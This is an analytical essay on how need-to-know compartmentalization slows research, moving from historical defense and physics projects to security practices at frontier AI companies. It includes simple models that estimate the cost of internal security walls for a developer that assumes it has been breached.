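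Have Blue benefited from this kind of division. It used the pilot's seat from one fighter, the cockpit display from another and the navigation system from a bomber. An Air Force major took six engines from General Electric's assembly line and sent them to California by roundabout routes so nobody would know who was getting them. The engine makers' ignorance did little harm because the engines were finished and Lockheed already knew how they behaved. But the aircraft's strange shape made it unstable in every direction, so Lockheed had to develop its own flight control system, with help from engineers who understood the rest of the design.

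When parts are less independent, developing them separately can leave them incompatible. According to Rich, this happened with the B-1 and B-2 bombers when separate organizations developed the aircraft and their electronics and weapons. On the B-1, Rockwell built the airframe while the Air Force kept control of the electronics, and fixing the mismatch cost millions. Rich blamed poor management and did not mention need-to-know rules, but those rules would make the same mistake easier to make and harder to notice.

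How much a need-to-know rule delays a project depends on how often a change in one part affects another. Suppose a project consists of 100 consecutive changes that take a week each, and the rule adds two weeks whenever a change affects another team. If five changes do, the project takes 110 weeks, a slowdown factor of 1.1. If 40 do, it takes 180 weeks, a factor of 1.8.

Managers can reduce the number of such changes by agreeing on good interfaces, but that requires someone who understands the whole product. Early in a research project there may be no such person, as the origins of implosion showed. By the time people understand a project well enough to divide it cleanly, much of the research may be over. This supports the 1970 task force's view that secrecy suits manufacturing better than early research, although early research may be what a developer most wants to protect.

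### Walls that check results

When two teams work without seeing each other's designs, each team's result can also serve as a check on the other's. Lockheed and Northrop designed their competing B-2 proposals this way, and both arrived at a flying wing. Rich found out only when a visiting official saw the model on his desk and asked how he had got Northrop's design. The companies duplicated much of their work, but their agreement was some evidence that they had found the right shape. The evidence would have been stronger if Northrop's founder had not already made flying wings famous in the 1940s.

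CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, deliberately funds this kind of duplication. Its two largest research teams, ATLAS and CMS, each have about 3,000 scientists and study collisions produced by the same machine, the Large Hadron Collider. Di Stefano and Micheli (2019), in *Until Lions Become Lambs*, explain that CERN created two competing teams so that each could confirm the other's discoveries. A physicist on ATLAS told them that people who hear about a rival's possible discovery may "suddenly" see it in their own data, without intending to cheat.

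Suppose two teams each have a 1 percent chance of finding a particular false signal. If they work independently, the chance that both find it is 1 in 10,000. If hearing about the first team's result would lead the second team to find the same signal half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 200. Hiding the result from the second team therefore makes a false confirmation 50 times less likely.

The restrictions are much narrower than a general need-to-know rule. The teams freely exchange technical information, such as software tools. They keep new physics results to themselves, but according to one physicist, a team that thinks it has made a discovery tells the other a week before announcing it. A week is too short to start an analysis but may be enough to finish one. Each team has thousands of people who can look for mistakes in its work. Results still leak between the teams, which have offices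 in the same building and share a coffee shop. An ATLAS physicist said that people often know what the other team is about to present.

Access rules sometimes cause delay even here. ATLAS physicists once wanted to give a theoretical physicist in Italy access to the data behind one analysis. The approval procedure would have taken longer than publishing the result, so they didn't bother.

Rivalry inside a team may also make its members more willing to share knowledge with outsiders. Di Stefano and Micheli found that CMS scientists felt more competition with their own colleagues and identified less with their team than ATLAS scientists did. One CMS scientist said they would never have "dared" to ask the colleague beside them about a possible discovery. An experiment sent to 5,732 scientists on both teams asked how they would deal with an imaginary colleague or rival. ATLAS scientists tended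 to keep knowledge within their team, while CMS scientists were more inclined to share it with the other team. The choice was hypothetical and the teams differ in many ways, but dividing staff into competing compartments may not make them better at keeping secrets.

### Hiding failures from hindsight

Confidentiality might also encourage people to try risky ideas. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) models a manager who expects critics to compare each decision with the best choice in hindsight. Rejecting a project can then embarrass the manager if the project would have succeeded, even if the rejection was sensible at the time.

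In their example, a safe project is worth 4 in either of two equally likely markets. A novel project is worth 8 in one market and 0 in the other. The manager can study both projects and receive a report that points to the right market three times in four. If the report points to the market where the novel project is worth 8, choosing that project is worth 6 on average. Otherwise the manager chooses the safe project, worth 4. Studying both is therefore worth 5 on average, compared with 4 for never looking at the novel one.

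Now suppose critics blame the manager when the chosen project turns out worse than the best one they can see, and the manager loses K for each point of shortfall. If critics see both projects, the average shortfall is 1 point, so studying both is worth 5 − K. If the manager can hide the novel project unless it goes ahead, critics can't blame the manager for rejecting it. The average shortfall then drops to half a point, and studying both is worth 5 − K/2.

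| Strength of blame (K) | Study both, with full disclosure | Study both, with rejected projects kept secret | Study only the safe project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4 |

When K is between 1 and 2, the manager studies the novel project under confidentiality but ignores it under full disclosure. Below 1, the manager studies it even under full disclosure. Above 2, the manager ignores it even under confidentiality, because critics can still see a novel project that goes ahead and fails.

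Cheung and Wang's example shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. It also concerns what managers tell investors or superiors, while need-to-know rules mostly restrict what colleagues tell each other. If other groups cannot see the rejected experiments, they may repeat them. A laboratory could instead let researchers read records of failures but keep those records out of performance reviews.

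Rich worried about this kind of blame. Stealth was one of the first projects after he took over, and he imagined executives saying that Johnson would never have tried anything so dubious. He told Lockheed's president, Larry Kitchen, about the project anyway. Kitchen asked Rich to keep the cost down and to tell him first if anything went wrong, then approved it. The company's board later put up $10 million.

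## Internal walls at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies will have to find out how much of their research can be divided into parts that teams can develop separately. They already restrict internal access to some of it, and RAND has described how much further they might need to go to keep secrets from a powerful state. There is little evidence of how much these restrictions slow research. It consists mainly of RAND's scenarios and expert opinions, employees' complaints to journalists, and a few remarks by the companies.

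### Why insights are harder to wall off than weights

Model weights are a file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. RAND's earlier scale for protecting weights forbids copies on laptops at its second level and above. Researchers can still run experiments on the model without holding a copy.

An algorithmic insight exists in many places at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe, which is recorded in code and internal documents and remembered by the people who developed it. If a company restricts access only to the code, the recipe could still leak through the documents or the people. Many employees also need the insight to do their jobs, since engineers can't use a faster way to train a model unless they know about it.

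An insight's value doesn't seem to be strongly linked to how easy it is to protect. Participants in RAND's workshop said the transformer, the design behind modern language models, rests on an idea so compact that it could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

Another difference is that stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen insight helps only a thief who has chips, data and engineers. But the insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of insights bring three halvings, so a rival who obtained them all could match a result with an eighth of the computing power.

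A company may still decide to guard its weights more tightly than its insights. In one of RAND's examples, a company protects its weights at the fourth of five security levels and its insights only at the second, because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

### One question at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their insight security levels (ISLs) by describing how one request would be handled at each level. Dr. Chen works on the team that selects training data at an imaginary AI company. Another team has a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors need. To decide which data to prioritize, Dr. Chen needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

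| Level | Adversary it should stop | How Dr. Chen gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | She opens the other team's files and reads the full recipe |
| ISL2 | A capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Someone in the recipe's compartment writes a sanitized summary, which reaches her through a monitored channel |
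| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Two people from that compartment must approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique marker |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Administrators who may not see technical content pass on her request, and the answer comes back by hand on removable media |

At ISL1 Dr. Chen hardly notices the security. She logs in with a second form of identification, and software watches her computer for intruders.

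Need-to-know starts at ISL2 as an informal habit. Managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, relying more on judgement than on technical barriers. Dr. Chen also has to use approved browser extensions and secure channels. RAND expects little burden on daily work at this level, and it is probably right about delay. But Dr. Chen also stops seeing the recipe at ISL2, so she loses any ideas about data it might have given her, even if her daily work is barely slower.

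At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own secrecy agreement. Dr. Chen can no longer do research on her own laptop or plug in a USB drive. Her computer restricts copying and screenshots, she has to keep her desk clear, and software monitors for unusual behavior. Her request triggers an alert because nobody has sent anything from the recipe's compartment to hers before. The alert is sensible, since a spy might collect material from several compartments. But researchers who combine distant ideas also make unusual requests, and some may stop asking if each request brings a call from security.

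Under ISL4, she must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. She can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards screen her when she leaves a secure workspace. She has to take vacations, partly so that irregularities can be discovered while she is away. At work she has no wireless internet and no AI coding assistant that runs on outside computers. Any document she bases on the summary carries the same restrictions, so her own team's work also becomes harder to share.

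At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not even know who works on the recipe. The most sensitive research takes place in isolated, hardened buildings, and she may have to live on site. Some insights are open only to people with a government clearance or its equivalent, which could shut foreign researchers out of the company's most important work. These rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

Under ISL5, people in the top compartments may belong to only one at a time, and must wait through a cooling-off period before moving to another. RAND calls this rule "particularly challenging" because AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. In the model of combinations, the odds improved noticeably when a single engineer could read two compartments, which the rule forbids.

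The summary may also leave out something Dr. Chen needs. In an open company she could ask again and have the answer in minutes, but at ISL5 every follow-up question goes through the whole procedure. The administrators who handle it can't tell whether she has asked the right question.

### What RAND's experts knew and disputed

RAND held its workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, another ten contributed remotely, and researchers interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack was for each class of adversary and how well the defenses would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

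RAND lists eight of the 20 participants under security engineering or security leadership, three under human intelligence, three under hardware security, and only one each under AI research and AI safety. Nobody timed a research task with and without the restrictions. The study is therefore much better evidence about how to stop spies than about what would slow research.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect friction to become noticeable at ISL3, which they compare to what security-conscious defense contractors already live with. They expect ISL4 and ISL5 to fundamentally change how a company operates. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and on the importance of compartmentalization. Those from traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping, or their expense, while those from intelligence agencies mostly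 considered these measures essential against a foreign state.

The experts disagreed sharply about the measures that would do most harm to productivity and company culture. Neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that it would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's insights was worth the disruption. Their agreement that the harm would be large is some evidence that it would be, because security specialists have little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of their own methods. But it doesn't establish whether the highest levels of security would slow research by a tenth or by half.

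### OpenAI's tents and its shared code

OpenAI began tightening its internal security in the summer of 2024 and went further after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI believed had copied its own. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* summarizes a 2025 Financial Times report on these changes, including a policy called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. The company also introduced fingerprint scanners and kept some of its technology on computers that never connect to the internet.

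Some employees found the tents almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one anonymous person told the Financial Times. OpenAI later refined the policy. Without summaries, managers must either show an outsider the whole project or do without their help, even when the outsider needs only one fact. RAND's scheme is meant to avoid this by giving Dr. Chen a summary. Because the quotation comes from one person and OpenAI did finish o1, the complaint shows that the tents caused trouble but not how much they slowed the work.

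*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a more open company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which are outside services. Employees had been warning managers and the board about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022.

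On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents later arrested one of its engineers and charged him with planting it. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that the practices Reuters described led to the incident. Narrower permissions for the AI tool might have kept the documents about the executives' visits from him, but walls between research teams would not have kept an employee out of a conference room.

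By then OpenAI was already changing its approach. In August the executive Thibault Sottiaux had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources. This is one of the few specific public examples of security taking resources from other work. It is hard to estimate how much research was lost, if any, because production engineers usually keep software running for users and much of the security work may be needed only once.

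OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. A spokesperson called the company one of the most targeted organizations in the world and said its recent actions showed the security program "identifying risks and responding decisively". Radar Digital also reports that three sources complained of irregular security reviews for changes to internal research tools. OpenAI says it now reviews them periodically, and on 2 November it announced a new round of security tests with an outside company.

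The two accounts of OpenAI are compatible if the company restricted access to a few projects and left most of its code open to employees. This arrangement would resemble what the 1970 task force on secrecy recommended. It preserves much of the benefit of openness, provided the important secrets are in the restricted projects. The employees who complained evidently thought too many of those secrets were left unrestricted.

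### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic already had compartments in 2023, when it had roughly 150 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described them in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Anthropic called its more efficient designs "compute multipliers", because each was equivalent to having more computing power, and told people about each one only if they needed to know. Very few employees could therefore leak all of the secrets, though more could leak one. Amodei said that a company of 1,000 where everyone knows every secret is sure to have both a leaker and a spy.

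Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 people know it, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one leaks it. If only 30 know it, the chance falls to 3 percent. If there are ten such secrets, each known to a different 30 people, the chance that at least one leaks is 26 percent, but a single leaker can reveal only one of the ten.

Amodei encouraged other companies to do the same. He also conceded that a state would succeed if it made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority. The measures were only a few months old, and he did not mention any effect on research. People in a company that small can easily work out whom to ask, so Anthropic's experience is weak evidence of how much the same rules would slow research at a much larger company.

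Much less is public about internal walls at Google DeepMind and other developers. McKay mentions that US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing Google's AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. The case is a reason Google might want internal walls, but it doesn't show which ones Google has.

### A compartment for code-breaking

In December 2026 a dispute broke out over restrictions on a single research topic. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said the public faced no immediate threat from them.

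Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The NSA pushed back on these reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

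In their statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they had restricted access to the findings, and they were not publishing their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They seem to have accepted limits on who could see the results while resisting a halt to the work. Confining the work to a small team is somewhere between these two measures, because research continues but mathematicians elsewhere in the company who might contribute are kept out.

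This is a relatively good case for walls. Other organizations can protect themselves by switching to the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, and the secret matters less as they switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. The restrictions may also have worked for a while, since VandeHei says the companies' talks with the government began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

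On the other hand, two companies made such discoveries separately within a short period. A third could do the same, and access lists at Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't prevent it. An ordinary insight into training models has fewer of the advantages. Colleagues can't make full use of it without understanding it, and there is no date after which its theft stops mattering.

### When AI agents do the research

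RAND's scenarios are about people. As AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do more of the research, some drawbacks of need-to-know rules shrink and others grow.

Agents are most useful when they can read widely. An agent that investigates a failed training run may have to search several teams' code, logs and records of earlier failures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access may show restricted material to unauthorized users. Agents also remove an accidental protection. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's shared repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but agents can now sift through that much material.

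The simplest remedy is to give an agent the same permissions as the person using it. The agent then can't reveal anything that person couldn't open, but it also can't tell Dr. Chen how the recipe depends on her data. Alternatively, the agent could read everything and filter its answers, but a thief who controlled it could then reach every compartment, as with the chief engineer in the model of combinations.

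Filtering is difficult because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal the recipe. If the recipe consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, there are more than a million possible recipes, but 20 well-chosen questions are enough to identify the right one. A monitoring system might detect the pattern, or it might wrongly flag a thorough researcher for theft.

Training a model on the company's own research creates a similar problem that is harder to undo, because the model may expose what it learned in every compartment where people use it. From ISL2 onwards, RAND's levels therefore call for control over the use of insights as training data.

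A company can confine AI agents more easily than people. Agents don't wait eight months for a clearance or resign because they can't publish. The company can give an agent only the files it needs and erase its working memory afterwards, whereas the engineers in the Joint Security Commission's report still remembered the secret after losing access to it. An agent could also read the files in two compartments, look for connections, and pass on only what a reviewer approves before the company deletes the agent's notes. This might recover some of the ideas that sealed compartments prevent. But the machine running the agent would temporarily hold both compartments' secrets, and the reviewer would need to understand both.

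Confinement can still make an agent's work worse, even if the agent never complains. Copies of one model tend to think alike. In the map-search experiment with language models, almost every copy made the same first guess. Copies in separate compartments are therefore likely to repeat each other's work, and copies that check each other may all miss the same error.

Waiting also matters more when the work is fast. If an experiment takes people ten days and getting access to the data takes two, the wait adds 20 percent. If AI agents cut the experiment to one day and approval still takes two, the whole job takes three times as long as it would without the wait. A company could let another AI system approve the requests, but then it would have to trust that system to judge who needs to know what.

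### Whether the friction is worth it

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote in a post quoted by AsiaOne that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries. Four months later, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers, which suggests that a company will give up some speed voluntarily, though perhaps only once the danger looks immediate.

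The argument for accepting the friction is that a company's interests can differ from its country's. An American developer that slowed by 10 percent might lose its lead over another. If all American developers slowed equally, none would lose ground to the others. The country would gain on a foreign rival that had been stealing from them if the walls slowed that rival by more than 10 percent. DePue's prediction fits this argument because it describes what companies do when each decides alone, which is a reason for a common rule, set by the government or by agreement.

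The case for walls depends on whether the rival could discover most of the insights itself and whether it could steal them despite the walls, both of which are hard to know. If it could do either, American developers would slow their research for little benefit. The case is strongest when the rival has plenty of chips and engineers but lacks the ideas.

A company that introduces restrictions gradually can find out which ones do harm and adjust them, as OpenAI did with its tents. If it waits for a crisis, it may have to impose them all at once. Secure buildings and vetting programs also take years to set up, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need them to start planning early.

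Measures also differ greatly in how much they slow a researcher. Guards and stronger doors take up very little working time. Cutting the office off from the internet slows work more, because researchers constantly use outside software and documentation. Another time-consuming rule would require a randomly chosen colleague to inspect all the code and commands whenever a researcher does something unusual with the weights. The random choice makes it harder for two conspirators to approve each other's work. But if a researcher needs 20 inspections a day and each takes ten minutes, colleagues spend more than three hours a day checking one person's work.

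*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, describes an effort to design security that slows research less. The group includes more than 50 people from AI companies, data centers, chip suppliers and national security. It starts from RAND's scale for securing model weights and looks for ways to reach the highest level while keeping research productive. It wants American AI companies to be able to switch to that level within three to six months of deciding to. The group acknowledges that current best practices fall short, and expects that without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach the highest level.

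The task force has not yet shown that this kind of security can be compatible with fast research. Its working groups cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. Better engineering in these areas could speed up logins, file transfers and code inspections, removing much of the delay that researchers notice. These improvements would help Dr. Chen less because they would not provide access to the recipe.

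## Estimating the cost for a developer that assumes breach

No AI company has published a figure for how much its internal walls slow research, so anyone who wants one has to build it from parts. Let f be the share of the work that depends on information across a wall, measured by how long it would take in an open company. Let d be how many times longer that work takes behind the walls. Then:

slowdown factor = 1 − f + f·d

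Suppose Dr. Chen, the imaginary data researcher in RAND's scenarios, has ten days of work, three of which depend on other teams' results. If those three days of work take twice as long, she needs 13 days, so f is 0.3, d is 2 and the factor is 1.3. If the whole company slows by the same factor, it makes 9.2 months of progress in a year, a loss of about 2.8 months.

The extra time can come from waiting for approval, from follow-up questions, or from repeating an experiment that another team has already run. The formula leaves out ideas that nobody has, because work on them never starts. Dividing the factor by the share of progress that remains would include them. In the earlier model of combinations, sealed compartments reduced a project's progress by 7.5 percent, which would raise a factor of 1.3 to 1.3 ÷ 0.925, or about 1.4.

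### What the lost months are worth

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models with no benchmark in common. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a slower rate of about threefold a year, based on older models.

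At the sixfold rate, an open developer ends the year needing a sixth of the computing power it needed at the start to get the same result. A developer with walls makes only 9.2 months of progress in that year, so it improves about fourfold, since 6^(9.2/12) is roughly 4. It then needs about 1.5 times as much computing power as the open developer. At the threefold rate, it needs about 1.3 times as much.

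Those figures cover algorithms only, and a developer with need-to-know rules can still buy chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold gain from algorithms, that is a fifteenfold improvement a year. If algorithmic progress slows by a factor of 1.3, the improvement falls to 11.6-fold, which leaves the developer only about 1.1 months behind after a year. If its training runs grow more slowly than fivefold a year, algorithms account for more of its progress, and the loss rises toward the algorithms-only figure of 2.8 months.

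Both yearly rates may already be out of date. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. By this measure, a company that loses 2.8 months now gives up as much improvement as it used to make in about 20 months. The measure comes from one company's models, tested on that company's own code, and it reflects larger training runs as well as better algorithms. But it suggests that a developer now gives up much more progress when it loses a month of research.

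### A low, a middle and a high case

| | Low case | Middle case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that depends on information across a wall (f) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Judgment |
| How many times longer that work takes (d) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Mostly judgment, with some evidence on delays |
| Slowdown factor | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.0 | Follows from f and d |
| Months of progress lost in a year | 0.6 | 2.8 | 6.0 | Follows from the factor |
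| Extra computing power needed after a year, at a sixfold yearly gain | 9% | 51% | 145% | Yearly gain estimated from benchmark scores |
| The same, at a threefold yearly gain | 5% | 29% | 73% | Yearly gain estimated from older models |

The share f is the weakest input. Allen's research on engineers suggests it could be small, because people mostly talk to those who sit near them. But AI researchers often combine insights from several areas, and nobody seems to have counted how often they need another team's unpublished results.

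There is a little more evidence for d. The engineers in the Joint Security Commission's report took several weeks to answer a question they could have settled in a meeting, so d can be far above 3 for a single task. It can also be close to 1 if a colleague writes a good summary the same day. The high case uses 3, as in the earlier example of an AI agent that waits two days for approval and then finishes an experiment in one day.

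The history gives a rough check on the result. If Szilard was right about the idea his colleagues missed, need-to-know rules slowed the bomb project by a factor of 1.15 to 1.35. Rich's estimate for stealth aircraft implies a factor of at most 1.25, and American biochemists who lost access to German research slowed by a factor of about 1.4. The middle case falls within this range. No study of need-to-know rules inside an organization has found a factor near 2, so the high case is more a warning about badly designed rules than a forecast. However, this history comes mostly from projects that succeeded, so it may understate the slowdown.

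### People and computing power

To pursue a new idea, a bomb designer mostly needed time, materials and colleagues, while an AI researcher also needs a share of the company's chips to test it and may have to wait for them. If chips are the main limit, slowing down the researchers does less harm.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to describe how the two inputs combine:

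software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Labor here includes both people and AI systems. With these exponents, a company that halved its labor and kept all its chips would still progress at 68 percent of its old rate. If walls make everyone take 1.3 times as long to do the same work, the company in effect loses 23 percent of its labor, and research slows by a factor of only 1.16.

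But walls between teams also waste chip time, because teams that cannot see each other's results run some of the same experiments. In the jet engine laboratory, two groups that shared nothing and tested coatings in random order spent about a quarter of their tests on repeats. The high case below uses that share, and the shares in the other cases are guesses.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
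|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown for people | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Slowdown for research, if nobody repeats an experiment | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Share of computing power spent on repeats | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Slowdown for research, with repeats | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.67 |
| Months of progress lost in a year | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

In the middle case, the limit on computing power reduces the annual loss from 2.8 months to 1.6, but repeated experiments raise it to 2.1. Better records would recover the half month lost to repetition. For example, the company could keep an index where researchers can check whether anyone has already tried an experiment, without seeing who tried it or why. The index would be valuable to a spy, but less so than the full results.

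The exponents are assumptions, and the two inputs may be harder to substitute for each other than the formula implies. Discussing Anthropic's growing output of code, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, makes the related point that faster coding adds little if something else is a strict bottleneck. Others at METR disagree with his modeling assumptions.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to walls. Suppose a company's chips are always busy, and its researchers could prepare 20 percent more experiments than the chips can run. If walls slow the researchers by a factor of 1.3, they can prepare only 92 percent of what the chips can run, so research slows by a factor of 1.08. If a tenth of the experiments are repeats, only 90 percent of the chips' time is useful, and the factor is 1.11. Speeding up access requests would not help then, because the repeats are the limit.

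### What AI agents change

If AI agents add labor faster than the company adds chips, computing power becomes a tighter limit on research than labor. Slow approvals then matter less, since another experiment is always ready to run, but duplicated experiments matter more, especially if the agents are copies of one model and tend to choose the same experiments.

Agents speed up research partly because they can read so much, so walls may remove some of the speedup, a loss that the formula for people leaves out. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study that included interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica, the study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed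 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

With the old pace set to 1 and the new pace to 2, AI assistance supplies 0.8 of the difference. If walls halved that contribution, the pace would fall to 1.6, a slowdown factor of 1.25 from this cause alone. Tadepalli thinks that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half, because a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. On that view, the same walls would slow research by a factor of at most 1.14.

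The figure of half is only an illustration. An agent that writes code for one team needs little from the others, so limits on its access would hardly affect it, but one that looks for the cause of a failed training run could lose most of its usefulness. A company could therefore reduce the loss by giving wide access only to the agents that need it, though this would carry some risk of theft.

### Whether a company could measure its own slowdown

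Overall measures of progress are probably too noisy to show the effect of need-to-know rules. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. If evaluators with unusual access cannot tell whether research has sped up by 10 percent or nearly tripled in speed, they are unlikely to notice a slowdown of 5 or 10 percent.

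Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be. It also does not depend on the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. A company could compare its loss trend before and after it introduced access rules. But OpenAI's trend became seven times steeper within a few months, and a change that large would hide the effect of almost any such rule.

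Measuring f and d directly would be easier. For a month, researchers could record each time they needed something from another team, how long they waited, and whether the answer was good enough. If the company introduced walls in some teams a few months before others, it could compare the two groups. This would still miss the conversations that nobody knew to ask for, but it would replace the two largest guesses in the estimate with measurements.

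*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of Anthropic's research AI systems perform and how the company allocates computing power. Both measurements would help in deciding how much weight to give labor and how much to give chips. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions make it harder for outsiders to estimate what restricting information within the company would cost.

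### Three ways to arrange the same company

Imagine an AI developer with 400 researchers in 20 teams of 20. Its insights are spread evenly among the teams, and 40 percent of the work needs something from another team. It has three options:

- It can build a strong outer fence and let everyone inside talk freely, as Los Alamos did.
- It can divide the teams into four large compartments of five teams each. Managers put related teams together, so only half of the needed information crosses a wall. People answer requests with summaries, and the affected work takes 1.5 times as long.
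- It can make each team its own compartment. All the needed information then crosses a wall, two people have to approve each answer, and the affected work takes 2.5 times as long.

| Design | Slowdown for people | Computing power spent on repeats | Slowdown for research | Months lost in a year | Share of insights one researcher could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence with open discussion | 1.0 | None | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
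| Four large compartments | 1.1 | 5% | 1.08 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Twenty small compartments | 1.6 | 20% | 1.43 | 3.6 | 5% |

The slowdowns are estimates based on judgment, while the last column follows from the design. The fence itself has drawbacks, such as the time new employees spend waiting for clearances, but all three designs share them.

The first few compartments provide most of the protection. Four compartments keep three quarters of the insights from any one researcher and delay research by less than a month a year. Moving to twenty protects another fifth of the insights but adds almost three months to the delay. Large compartments slow work so little partly because managers can group related teams. If they grouped teams at random, about 32 percent of the work would need information from another compartment instead of 20 percent, and people would slow by a factor of 1.16 rather than 1.1.

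Real insights are spread unevenly, so a spy would try to join the most valuable compartment and might take far more than a quarter of the value. Insights also differ in how easy they are to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain with a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. Even without compartments, a company might catch someone copying the pipeline by watching for large transfers, but the only reliable way to protect the trick is to limit how many people know it.

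Under every design, some people can also take more than the table suggests. Senior managers need access to multiple compartments, and system administrators may be able to open any file. If the company does not restrict its administrators, twenty compartments may stop a curious researcher but not an intruder with an administrator's password.

### What assuming a breach changes

All three designs can protect only later work, not weights or insights that an intruder has already copied. The next model may still depend mostly on insights from before the walls went up. In that case, the first model the walls properly protect will be the one after it.

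Stolen material loses value over time. If the developer keeps improving its models and the thief cannot keep up, the copied model is soon out of date. How much value it loses depends on how much of the next year's progress the thief also gets.

Suppose the thief begins the year knowing everything the developer knows and does no useful research of its own. It has one or three insiders placed at random among the developer's researchers, and each passes on everything in one compartment.

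| Design | Months of progress the developer makes | Months of it kept from a thief with one insider | Months of it kept from a thief with three insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence with open discussion | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four large compartments | 11.1 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Twenty small compartments | 8.4 | 8.0 | 7.2 |

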